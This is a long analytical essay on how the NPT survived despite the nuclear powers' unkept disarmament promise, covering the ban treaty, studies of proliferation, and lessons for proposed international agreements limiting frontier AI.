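Egypt refuses the protocol because of Israel. Its governments have said for years that they will take on no further inspection duties while Israel remains outside the NPT with uninspected nuclear facilities. Egypt has stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention on similar grounds.

Egypt's refusal rests more on the unkept promise of the 1995 resolution on the Middle East than on Article VI. Its complaint is therefore more specific than Brazil's and its condition is clearer, but the five nuclear-weapon states could not meet that condition on their own, because Israel would have to agree.

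Egypt's government also had something to gain from less inspection. In early 2005 the IAEA reported that Egypt had failed to declare several small nuclear experiments, some decades old. Egypt co-operated with the agency's inquiry and corrected its declarations. The protocol would have required it to declare far more about its research.

### The dispute over enrichment, 2004 to 2006

Many more governments objected when the United States tried to limit who could enrich uranium. The United States had good reason for concern. By early 2004 investigators had exposed a network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran had also hidden its enrichment programme from inspectors for nearly two decades. A country can build an enrichment plant lawfully under the NPT, run it under inspection and then leave the treaty on three months'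 notice with most of what it needs for a bomb.

On 11 February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that supplier countries refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any state that did not already have "full-scale, functioning" plants. He also wanted to allow only states that had signed the Additional Protocol to import civilian nuclear equipment from 2005. The IAEA's Mohamed ElBaradei preferred a five-year pause on new plants everywhere, followed by some form of international control. In 2006 the United States, Russia and four other countries that enriched uranium or hosted enrichment companies offered guaranteed supplies of reactor fuel to countries that chose not to enrich.

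Bush's proposal would have repeated the most resented feature of the NPT, its cut-off date, by favouring countries that had a working enrichment or reprocessing plant in 2004. Japan, Germany and the Netherlands, which have no nuclear weapons of their own, would have been on the favoured side with the nuclear powers. ElBaradei's proposed pause on new plants was fairer in form, but a country that already had enough plants would have lost little by it.

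In September 2006, while the Security Council was demanding that Iran stop enriching uranium, the leaders of the Non-Aligned Movement issued a statement at their Havana summit supporting Iran's position. It reaffirmed the right of all states to develop peaceful nuclear energy without discrimination. Brazil's 2015 report argues more bluntly that this right is older than the NPT, which only recognised it, and that proposals to limit its exercise "should be firmly rejected".

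Several of the objectors were thinking of their own enrichment plants. Brazil opened its facility at Resende in May 2006, Argentina and South Africa were interested in reviving theirs, and Iran needed diplomatic cover. But most of the movement's members had no power reactor and no prospect of enriching uranium. They would have given up nothing practical under Bush's rule, so their objection is better evidence of principle, or at least solidarity, than Brazil's or Iran's.

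The resistance largely worked. The Nuclear Suppliers Group never adopted Bush's ban. In 2011 it agreed on a list of conditions for enrichment sales, which included the Additional Protocol but let Argentina and Brazil qualify through their joint inspection agency. As members, both could have blocked the conditions. The IAEA did create a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, which received its first uranium in 2019, but countries can apply to buy from it without giving up the right to enrich.

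These refusals could stop the nuclear powers from adding new restrictions but could not make anyone disarm, so some governments decided to change the rules on the weapons themselves.

### From a sentence in 2010 to a mandate in 2016

The ban treaty grew out of a sentence in the final document of the 2010 review conference. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had pressed members to discuss what nuclear weapons do to people, and the conference expressed its "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". The five nuclear-weapon states accepted the sentence, which did not require them to do anything.

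Focusing on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear war gave other governments a new basis for joining the disarmament debate. Ireland and Costa Rica have no say in the balance between American and Russian missiles, but fallout and crop failures would affect them too, so they can claim a direct interest. Campaigners had already used this approach against landmines and cluster munitions, and in both cases a group of willing governments wrote a ban without the largest military powers.

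Norway held a conference on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons in Oslo in March 2013. It drew 127 governments, but the five nuclear-weapon states jointly stayed away. Participants concluded that no state or international body could cope adequately with the immediate emergency after a nuclear explosion. Mexico hosted a second conference in Nayarit in February 2014, which 146 governments attended. The Marshall Islands gave a speech there that it later cited in court. The third, in Vienna that December, drew 158 governments, this time including the United States and Britain. Austria closed it with a pledge to "fill the legal gap" on prohibiting and eliminating nuclear weapons, and more than 120 states eventually endorsed the pledge.

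The supporters then turned to the General Assembly because it decides by vote rather than by consensus. In August 2016 an Assembly working group in Geneva voted 68 to 22, with 13 abstentions, to recommend negotiations. In December the Assembly adopted Resolution 71/258 by 113 to 35, again with 13 abstentions. The resolution called a conference for 2017 to negotiate a legally binding ban on nuclear weapons, "leading towards their total elimination", according to the mandate quoted in UNODA's *Treaty overview*. The conference would follow the Assembly's rules of procedure, so a two-thirds majority could settle the text if talks deadlocked.

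The United States took the proposed ban more seriously than it had taken any non-aligned statement. In October 2016 it sent its NATO allies a paper warning that a ban could damage the alliance's nuclear arrangements. The paper urged them to vote against the resolution rather than abstain, and to stay out of any talks.

Negotiators of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons met in New York for a week in March 2017 and for just over three weeks in June and July. On 7 July, 122 states voted to adopt the treaty. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, cast the only vote against, and only Singapore abstained. Most of the 122 belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, but Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico, which are not members, had led the effort alongside Nigeria and South Africa.

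India stayed away from the ban treaty talks, saying that the proper place for them was the Conference on Disarmament, where it had a veto. For half a century India had complained that the NPT set different rules for different countries, but that objection did not apply to the ban treaty, which set the same rules for all.

Avoiding the consensus rule let the supporters write the text they wanted without the nuclear powers' agreement. It also led them to produce a text that no nuclear power was willing to sign.

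### What the ban treaty requires

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (TPNW, 2017) bans members from developing, testing, making, acquiring, possessing or stockpiling nuclear weapons. Members may not use or threaten to use them, transfer or receive them, or let another country station them on their territory. They also may not "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do these things, which makes it hard for a member to rely on an ally's nuclear protection. Members cannot exempt themselves from any article by attaching a reservation.

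The ban treaty's prohibition on possession changes nothing for most members, since the NPT already forbids them to possess nuclear weapons. Its bans on threats, stationing and assistance go further than the NPT. In the preamble, members also affirm an obligation to pursue and "bring to a conclusion" disarmament negotiations, adopting the International Court of Justice's reading of the duty over the narrower one that the United States defends.

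Article 4 of the ban treaty gives a nuclear-armed country two ways to join. It can dismantle its arsenal first, then join and co-operate with an international authority that verifies what it has done. Or it can join while still armed, in which case it must take its weapons out of operation immediately and, within 60 days, submit a plan for destroying them with legally binding dates. It negotiates the plan with the authority, and the other members have to approve it. At their first meeting, in Vienna in 2022, the members set a limit of ten years for destroying the weapons, with a possible extension of up to five years. A country that hosts another's weapons has 90 days to have them removed.

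The members have to designate the verifying authority themselves. If a nuclear-armed country joined before they had done so, the UN secretary-general would have to call a special meeting.

| | NPT | Ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who may have nuclear weapons | Five members | No member, apart from one that joins while armed and is carrying out a destruction plan |
| Using or threatening to use them | No ban | Banned |
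| Deadline for disarmament | None | Ten years, with a possible extension of up to five |
| Who verifies disarmament | Nobody named | An authority that the members designate |
| Amendment | A majority, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member on the IAEA's board | Two thirds of members |
| Withdrawal | Three months' notice | Twelve months' notice, and not during an armed conflict |

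The ban treaty contains nearly everything that the superpowers had kept out of Article VI in 1967 and 1968, including deadlines. But its detailed duties fall on countries with nuclear weapons, which are bound only if they join.

The treaty also requires members to help victims of nuclear use and testing on their own territory and to clean up contaminated land. Members with the means must help affected members do this. These duties already apply and account for much of the members' practical work.

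### The first review conference, 2026

The treaty came into force on 22 January 2021, 90 days after the fiftieth ratification. Its first review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, under Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa. By then the treaty had 75 full members, and 26 more countries had signed but not ratified it, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together they make up slightly more than half of the world's countries.

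More countries took part in the review of the nuclear ban treaty than in any of the three earlier meetings, according to *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (Parke, 2026). Melissa Parke directs the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition that won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its work on the treaty. Forty-six countries attended as observers, according to *核兵器は人類の脅威 なくす決意新たに* (洞口, 2026), a report in the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper. Japan's government did not attend as an observer.

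Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the ban treaty's members adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. Half a year earlier, the NPT's members had failed to agree on anything of substance. But consensus was easier for the ban treaty's members because the countries most likely to object had not joined.

In the declaration, members pledged to challenge "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), a Jiji Press report. They called on every other country to join and asked nuclear-armed states to keep effective human control over nuclear weapons as artificial intelligence enters command and early-warning systems.

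The decisions on victims were more concrete. Members agreed to create a voluntary mechanism to match affected countries and communities with those able to help. They did not establish the international trust fund that was supposed to pay for longer-term assistance, but a special committee will work out how to organise, run and finance it. Funding is particularly difficult for this treaty. Article 7 makes any member that has used or tested nuclear weapons responsible for helping the countries it harmed, but every country that has tested them remains outside the treaty, so governments that did none of the damage would have to pay.

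The members will next meet in late November 2028, with Indonesia as chair. They need new members and also adopted a work plan for recruiting them. The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* counted 74 ratifications in September 2025, so the treaty gained only one full member in the next 14 months.

Some of the loudest critics of the nuclear powers have been slow to commit to the ban treaty. Brazil signed it the day it opened for signature in September 2017, but its Congress made little progress on ratification. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor records that a committee rapporteur recommended approval in August 2023, that another deputy wrote a dissenting opinion, and that the committee still had to hold a public hearing. Egypt voted for the treaty in 2017 but has never signed it.

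### Objections and replies

Critics of the treaty point out first that no nuclear-armed country negotiated it or has joined. On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France said they did "not intend to sign, ratify or ever become party to it". Countries under American nuclear protection have not joined either. When Foreign Minister Toshimitsu Motegi announced in November 2026 that Japan would not observe the treaty's review conference, he said that a world without nuclear weapons could not be reached without involving nuclear-armed countries, according to News On Japan's *Japan Declines to Attend Nuclear Disarmament Conference as Observer* (2026).

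The treaty's supporters mostly concede that it will not eliminate any weapons by itself, but dispute how much that matters. The Arms Control Association concedes this but thinks the treaty can help make nuclear weapons less legitimate. The ICRC's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* calls it an "indispensable building block". ICAN argues from history that governments outlaw a type of weapon first and eliminate it later, because outlawed weapons lose status and then funding.

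Earlier weapons bans give mixed support to the idea that stigma can lead states to disarm. Chemical weapons are the best example, but the United States and Russia joined that ban and destroyed their declared stocks under inspection. Landmines are a closer parallel to nuclear weapons because the largest military powers stayed out of the ban. That ban seemed for two decades to restrain even some countries that had not joined, but Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left it in 2025 and early 2026 because they feared Russia. If fear of a neighbour can drive members out of a landmine ban, stigma alone is unlikely to persuade a frightened government to give up nuclear weapons. The nuclear ban treaty has so far had no visible effect on arsenals, and the number of warheads available for use has kept rising since it was adopted.

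The second criticism concerns inspection. The ban treaty requires ordinary members to have the full inspection agreement that the NPT requires, and to keep any other inspection arrangements they had in force when they joined. It does not require the Additional Protocol, although several European delegations wanted it to. Critics call this a missed chance, and they have a point, because a treaty meant to lead to a world without nuclear weapons will need inspectors who can find hidden ones. Supporters answer that the ban treaty is stricter than the NPT for countries that already have a protocol, because they can no longer drop it. They add that formerly nuclear-armed members would need an agreement strong enough to give credible assurance that they have no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The negotiators might also have lost Brazil's support if they had set a stricter rule for everyone.

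The nuclear powers also say that the ban treaty undermines the NPT by competing with it. The ban treaty's preamble calls the NPT the "cornerstone" of disarmament and non-proliferation, but Article 18 preserves members' duties under other agreements only "where those obligations are consistent with the Treaty", which appears to give the ban treaty priority in a conflict. In practice, the treaty's supporters have the stronger case. No country has left the NPT for the ban treaty, and a ban treaty member that left the NPT would still have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The NPT review conferences of 2022 and 2026 broke down over Ukraine and Iran, not over the ban treaty.

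The ban treaty's reliance on public pressure raises a political objection that is harder to answer than the legal ones. Campaigners can press governments in Berlin, The Hague or Canberra to reject nuclear weapons, and voters there may listen, but campaigners have no comparable way to press the governments in Moscow, Beijing or Pyongyang. If the pressure works at all, it is likely to work first on democracies that host or rely on American weapons, which could leave Western governments making concessions that their rivals do not match. Supporters reply that the treaty sets the same terms for every nuclear-armed country, but the public pressure they rely on to bring those countries in is much weaker in some than in others.

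## Whether the unmet promise weakened non-proliferation

Article VI is a useful warning only if breaking the promise did harm. Governments and campaigners have predicted such harm since the 1960s, but they make two different claims. The strong claim is that states build nuclear weapons because the nuclear powers keep theirs. The weak claim is that states stay unarmed but become less willing to enforce the rules or accept stricter ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) came close to the weak claim when it argued that the few states with nuclear weapons must show they are willing to eliminate them in order to keep nearly 200 states motivated over time.

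The history of nuclear programmes gives the strong claim very little support. The weak claim is probably true, but the effect looks modest and is hard to measure.

### Countries that sought the bomb after 1970

If broken disarmament promises drove countries to arm, at least some of the countries that pursued nuclear weapons after 1970 should have done so for that reason. The table lists the best-known cases.

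| Country | Position under the NPT | What it did | Usual explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Never joined | Tested in 1974 and 1998 | China, Pakistan and national status |
| Pakistan | Never joined | Began a weapons programme in 1972 and tested in 1998 | Defeat by India in 1971 |
| South Africa | Outside until 1991 | Built six devices, then dismantled them | Isolation under apartheid and fear of Soviet-backed forces nearby |
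| Iraq | Member | Ran a secret programme that inspectors uncovered in 1991 | Rivalry with Iran and Israel |
| Libya | Member | Secretly bought centrifuge technology, then gave up its programme in 2003 | Rivalry with Israel, and prestige |
| North Korea | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 | Tested in 2006 | Fear of the United States and South Korea |
| Iran | Member | Organised weapons research until 2003, according to the IAEA, though Iran denies it | War with Iraq, then fear of Israel and the United States |

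India comes closest to fitting the strong claim, but it too had a hostile neighbour with nuclear weapons. The other six would have had much the same enemies or ambitions even if Washington and Moscow had been negotiating disarmament seriously.

The strong claim also predicts far more nuclear-armed states than there are. Adam Scheinman (2021), a former American non-proliferation envoy, recalls that forecasters in the 1960s expected 20 to 25 before long. There are nine, the same number as in the early 1990s, as South Africa has since left the group and North Korea has joined it. More than 30 countries have explored acquiring nuclear weapons, so most of them decided against it or gave up.

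Several of those decisions came in the early 1990s, when the American and Russian arsenals were shrinking fastest. Argentina and Brazil opened their nuclear facilities to full inspection, South Africa disarmed, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. This timing is consistent with the view that disarmament encourages restraint, but the end of the Cold War helps to explain both the cuts and some of the renunciations. Argentina and Brazil had also already replaced their military governments in the 1980s.

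### How disarmament could affect other countries' choices

Jeffrey Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, sorted the arguments for and against a link between disarmament and non-proliferation. In a direct link, the nuclear powers' actions lead another state to seek weapons. In an indirect link, their failure to disarm makes other states unwilling to help with enforcement, which makes it easier for anyone who wants a bomb to get one. These two links correspond roughly to the strong and weak claims.

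Most sceptics say there is no link between disarmament and proliferation, because regional enemies and domestic politics drive proliferation. Some expect the opposite effect, that American disarmament would frighten allies who rely on American protection into building nuclear weapons of their own.

Knopf looked for possible links in five places: security calculations, the treaty's institutions and the bargaining around them, norms about nuclear weapons, domestic politics, and the psychology of individual leaders. In each he found ways the nuclear powers' conduct could matter and reasons it might not. The Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, Knopf's summary of the article, uses India to show the problem with denying any link. Regional rivalry drove India's programme, but one of India's rivals was China, a nuclear-weapon state with an Article VI obligation.

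Knopf thinks fairness is the strongest reason to expect a link. The nuclear powers ask other states to take on new duties, such as the Additional Protocol, without having carried out their own. Psychological research shows that people who feel cheated can react strongly, and Knopf thinks some governments may withhold co-operation even though they would be worse off if more countries had the bomb.

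This plausibly describes how some diplomats feel, but it is harder to show that their feelings determine what governments do. Foreign ministries act on instructions, and a government can cite a grievance to justify what it already wanted to do, as Brazil's refusal of the Additional Protocol suggests.

Knopf's reasoning is also limited to showing that a link probably exists somewhere, since the arguments against one do not hold in every case. It cannot establish how large the link is. Knopf expects the benefit of a renewed commitment to disarmament to be "modest", much less than many speeches at review conferences imply.

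### A test using the size of the American arsenal

Matthew Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, tested statistically whether the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011 was related to what other countries did about nuclear weapons. He looked at whether states explored, pursued or acquired them, whether states gave sensitive nuclear help to countries without the bomb, and how governments voted on non-proliferation in the UN Security Council. He found no evidence that arsenal size was related to any of these. The result held when he measured American nuclear forces in other ways and when he analysed parts of the data separately.

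Kroenig's explanation is that security, economics and politics account for nearly all of the variation in what states do, so the American arsenal has little effect. If so, the United States cannot expect to gain restraint or votes from other states by cutting warheads, which weakens a common argument for disarmament. Kroenig's explanation fits the cases in the table above.

It is weaker evidence about Article VI. The American arsenal has one size each year, so there are at most 67 annual figures to compare, however many countries the dataset includes. Those figures mostly rise until 1967 and fall after that. Export controls, inspections, alliances and the Cold War itself were changing over the same decades, and statistics can't easily separate their effects from those of the arsenal. The treaty was also not in force for 25 of the 67 years, so Article VI did not bind the United States in those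 years.

A bigger difficulty is that warhead numbers are a poor measure of whether the promise was kept. Knopf points out that non-nuclear states pay less attention to totals than to policies that suggest the nuclear powers mean to keep their weapons permanently. Arsenals have shrunk a great deal since 1986, but complaints at review conferences have not subsided. A study that uses arsenal size would count those years as progress, while many of the governments whose behaviour it tries to explain saw a breach of the promise.

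Of the outcomes Kroenig tests, Security Council votes come closest to the weak claim. But the council has only 15 members, so most of the aggrieved governments have no vote in a given year. They have more influence over inspections and export rules, which he mostly leaves out.

### Votes on Iran

The dispute over Iran's nuclear programme is a rougher test of the weak claim. In February 2006 the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, by 27 votes to 3 with 5 abstentions. The Bush administration had by then abandoned the thirteen disarmament steps agreed in 2000, which gave aggrieved non-nuclear states a ready excuse to vote against reporting Iran. Brazil and Egypt voted in favour, while South Africa and Indonesia abstained.

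Conditions were much better in June 2010. The United States and Russia had signed New START two months earlier, and the review conference had just ended in agreement. Yet Brazil and Turkey voted against new Security Council sanctions on Iran that month. They had just negotiated a nuclear fuel deal with Iran and did not want it ignored, which explains their votes better than disarmament does.

If disarmament grievances had been decisive, Brazil's votes should have been reversed. Egypt's vote in 2006 is better evidence for the weak claim. The resolution's sponsors had accepted a clause linking the Iranian issue to the goal of a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which Egypt had been promised in 1995. That promise had made Egypt's support harder to win, but the sponsors could win it with wording alone.

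Systematic evidence about diplomats' motives is scarce, though it would be more useful than a few votes. Arms Control Today's *Experts Assess NPT Review Conference* presents five veteran diplomats' explanations of why the 2026 conference failed. Their experience makes their views valuable, but five people cannot represent more than 180 non-nuclear governments, and explaining why a conference failed does not establish why a government rejects an inspection agreement. A more useful study would interview officials from a range of countries about particular decisions and check their answers against internal records.

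### Whether the treaty itself made a difference

A broken promise can only have damaged the treaty's effectiveness if the treaty was limiting proliferation in the first place, and researchers also disagree about whether it was. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 quantitative studies, tabulated by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, whose results vary.

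Only ten countries have ever built their own nuclear weapons, so reclassifying one or two of them can change a study's result. It is also uncertain when programmes began, because governments hide them and historians disagree about when an interest in the bomb became an attempt to build one.

Self-selection is an even more serious problem. Ireland did not want a bomb and was among the first to join the NPT, while India wanted to keep the option and stayed out. A researcher who simply compared members with non-members would find that members build fewer bombs, even if the treaty had never changed any country's decision.

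Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this in their 2016 study. They used countries' records of joining other treaties to estimate how inclined each was to make such commitments, and adjusted for that when judging the effect of NPT membership. They concluded that the treaty had played an important part in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The correction is a clear improvement on a simple comparison, but it works only to the extent that a country's attitude to treaties in general reveals its attitude to the NPT. Pakistan, for example, stayed out much more because of India than because of its views on treaties.

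Fuhrmann and Lupu's reasons for expecting the treaty to work do not depend on disarmament. As CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* summarises them, the treaty gives members information about what others are doing, which makes cheating riskier, and domestic politics helps hold governments to what they signed. Both can work even if all five nuclear powers keep their arsenals. If Fuhrmann and Lupu are right, the NPT restrained its members during the decades when the disarmament promise went unmet. Their estimate cannot show whether the treaty would have restrained them more if the promise had been kept.

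### Why states comply anyway

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) use a game-theoretic model, in which each government's best choice depends on what the others do, to explain how the treaty could last. In the model, most states would rather go without the bomb in a world with few nuclear powers than have it in a world with many, so they willingly forgo it as long as others do too. A few states want the bomb regardless, and the two superpowers have to coerce them into going without it.

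Coercion takes substantial resources, and the superpowers can sustain it only because so few states need to be coerced. Each would also prefer to leave the coercion to the other, or could gain by letting its own friends arm, so they have to collude. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers learned to collude from experience in the 1960s, when France and China acquired the bomb and became much more difficult allies. Coe and Vaynman documented collusion in the negotiation and enforcement of the NPT. They also assembled data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply, and report that the data support the model's predictions.

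Leopoldo Nuti, a historian who reviewed the work for Maddux's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), doubts its claim about allies. He thinks the Soviet Union worried mainly about West Germany, and that the superpowers reached agreement because each could now destroy the other. This disagreement about why they began to co-operate doesn't affect the rest of the account, including the idea that most members comply because they want to.

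In this account, the promise to disarm has little effect on compliance. Most members comply because they want their neighbours to forgo nuclear weapons too, and because they expect somebody to act against a cheat. Resentment over Article VI could still do harm by making willing members reluctant, since each reluctant member makes enforcement harder. So far there have been too few of them to make enforcement unworkable.

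Jeffrey Kaplow (2014), in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, studied what might make willing members reluctant to comply. He assumes that each state finds compliance worthwhile only if enough other states comply. Suppose a government will keep its word as long as it expects at least nine members in ten to do the same. If inspectors expose several cheats and the government lowers its estimate to eight in ten, it starts cheating too. Kaplow tested this on violations of the non-proliferation rules and found strong support, with a record of violations making further violations more likely.

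Kaplow measured cheating on the rules against proliferation. The treaty's history suggests that governments react differently to unkept disarmament promises. If members had counted the failure to disarm under Article VI as a violation by the five most important parties, the treaty's compliance record would have looked terrible from the start, and Kaplow's mechanism would have produced far more cheating than there has been. Governments seem to see a neighbour's secret enrichment plant as a danger and an American missile programme as an injustice, and they are much more likely to arm in response to a danger.

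### A long record of survival, and the present strains

Experts have often expected the treaty to fail. After India's 1974 test, a CIA estimate described a "general erosion of support" for the treaty, and in 1982 American intelligence agencies judged that the non-proliferation system "clearly is in trouble". Since then membership has become almost universal, and North Korea is still the only country to have announced its withdrawal. According to CSIS, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. North Korea is close to an exception, because it separated plutonium while it was a member, although it left before testing a weapon.

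The attacks on Iran strain non-proliferation in a new way, because the sites hit in June 2025 were under IAEA inspection. Daryl Kimball (2025) of the Arms Control Association warned that the strikes would make a nuclear-armed Iran more likely and erode confidence in the non-proliferation system. PassBlue's *Will the NPT Review End Successfully* (2026) reported that the second attack, in February 2026, had deepened the nuclear powers' suspicions of one another.

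The treaty survived an earlier attack on an inspected facility, when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The United States joined the rest of the Security Council in condemning that attack, but in 2025 it took part in the attack on Iran's nuclear sites.

Other governments could draw opposite conclusions from the attacks on Iran. One is that cheating is dangerous, because the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its obligations. The other is that letting inspectors in does not protect a country, since North Korea, which expelled them and built a bomb, has not been attacked. The second conclusion would damage the treaty more than weak language on disarmament would.

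Some of America's allies have also begun to talk about nuclear weapons. In January 2023 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said that his country might build its own if the threat from North Korea grew. In March 2025 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland should look at options involving nuclear weapons. Both were worried that the United States might not defend their countries, rather than that it had failed to disarm, and deep American cuts would probably have made them more nervous. This fits some sceptics' prediction that disarmament would encourage allies to seek nuclear weapons, although Knopf's research on security guarantees found that allies tend to judge them more by the quality of the relationship than by the number of warheads.

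These worries point to the enforcers as the weak spot. Bell (2023) argues in *The Washington Quarterly* that the sources of American influence over would-be nuclear states are declining, so the United States will make fewer non-proliferation deals and have to offer more in return. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, a brief from January 2026, argues that rivalry among the United States, Russia and China is eroding the co-operation that the system rested on. Julia Macdonald had raised the same problem in the Maddux forum. In Coe and Vaynman's model, two superpowers share the work, and she asked what would happen if the United States could no longer do it alone and China did not want to help.

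None of this means that a wave of proliferation is coming. Nicholas Miller (2024) reviewed predictions that proliferation would speed up after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and found that they were partly overestimates. Past forecasters also predicted too much proliferation, but their forecasts covered a period when Washington and Moscow, despite their other disagreements, both worked to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

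### An unequal bargain can last

The NPT has lasted more than half a century even though the nuclear powers have not kept their main promise. Their failure led to the refusals and the ban treaty that followed, but they kept their arsenals and nearly every other country remained without nuclear weapons. A cynical official in Washington, Moscow or Beijing could reasonably regard that as a good deal.

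The same lesson may not hold for AI, though an incumbent could draw it and promise to share or relax restrictions later without much fear of the consequences. Most countries had their own reasons to do without nuclear weapons. A bomb is expensive and provokes the neighbours, and a country without one can still have hospitals, power stations and a growing economy. Limits on frontier AI could deprive a country of income and useful technology every year, and it would be less reassured that its neighbour was under the same limits. Members of an AI agreement might therefore abandon it sooner if the promised benefits did not arrive.

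The nuclear record is discouraging for countries on the other side of such a bargain. The treaty's survival kept non-nuclear states safer, but it also removed most of the pressure on the nuclear powers to disarm. A government's threat to leave becomes less believable the more it benefits from other countries' restraint. Before signing, it would have to decide whether the agreement was worth having even if the promise was never kept. Mexico's conduct in 1967 suggests that it thought the treaty was worth having on those terms, while India decided it was not.

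## What AI leaders offer the countries they would restrict

Before accepting limits on frontier AI, a government would want to know which countries are restricted, what they get in return, when they get it, and who decides that the time has come. Since 2024, researchers, company leaders and American officials have proposed plans to restrict some or all countries. Most of these plans define the limits precisely but give few details about what restricted countries would receive.

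### Plans that would limit everyone

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published the strictest plan in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The agreement would prohibit training runs that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and require the coalition's approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

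Unlike the NPT, the plan by Scher and colleagues would hold the leading powers to the same limits as everyone else, and they accept that the United States would give up its technological lead. Even so, their plan would favour whoever was ahead when it began. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the proposed limit. Companies could keep running models of that size, because the plan preserves the use of current AI, but a country that had not yet trained one would no longer be allowed to. Better training methods would narrow the gap, but the agreement would also restrict research into them.

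In return, other countries would keep their access to existing AI and be safer from a catastrophe that the authors think could kill everyone. They add that "security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use" could encourage governments to join, though no one would have a duty to provide the infrastructure. They also say that economic sanctions may be needed against governments that refuse.

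The halt would last until superintelligence can be built safely, which the authors say could take decades. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The council could admit other powerful states, but the authors want to keep it small so that the rules can change quickly. That is sensible because a limit that is safe this year may not be next year. But a small council also means that Nigeria or Indonesia would have to wait for the United States and China to agree that the danger had passed.

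The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published a gentler plan, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. The group calls the scenario, subtitled "Plan A", "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* reports that companies in several countries would develop AI slowly under a verified deal and disclose everything about their work except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

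That disclosure is the most substantial offer that any of these plans makes to countries outside the United States and China. As soon as the deal began, a laboratory in São Paulo or Bangalore could start learning how the best systems are made. But Plan A would also ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models are the easiest way for a country without a frontier company to have AI on machines it controls.

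Plan A's weak point is how countries would make decisions and settle disputes. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, quotes the plan as leaving bans on training practices to the judgement of "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)". The critic calls this half a deal. The plan explains in detail how governments would monitor computing power and how the United States and China could each destroy the other's, but it has no equivalent of the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure for settling disagreements short of destruction. The critic also doubts that democracies other than the United States would have much say, because China would object to a system in which they could outvote it.

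One of Plan A's authors replied that the group had argued about how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. The author wrote that even a loose deal with full transparency would be a significant improvement on the present. That may be true, but a small country gains little from a vote weighted by bargaining power it does not have.

Most other draft AI safety treaties include less about what poorer countries would get. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023. The training limits they found ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and under one proposal, governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. They left global inequality out of the review because the proposals did not directly apply to it. Their own proposed treaty would let a network of AI safety institutes pause dangerous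 development. The existing institutes they list are all in rich economies: Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada.

### Coalitions that others could join

A second family of plans starts with a group of friendly countries, which use their control of chips to bring in the rest. The American lawyer Cullen O'Keefe set out an early version in *Chips for Peace* (2024), a Lawfare article whose title alludes to Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Members would regulate their own frontier AI and share the benefits of safe AI widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also use their hold on the chip supply to stop non-members from undercutting them. His framework does not set amounts or dates for sharing the benefits.

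Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something similar but more combative in June 2026. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for a global coalition of democracies that makes it "less and less attractive to be outside it". Members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely with each other, test dangerous models, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression at home.

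The essay is ambiguous about which countries the coalition would cut off. Amodei wants it to deny the supply chain to "those outside it" in one sentence, and to "adversaries" a few lines later. He considers China an adversary, but Brazil, Vietnam or Kenya might be outside the coalition only because they hadn't joined. Whether they could buy chips would depend on which phrase governments followed.

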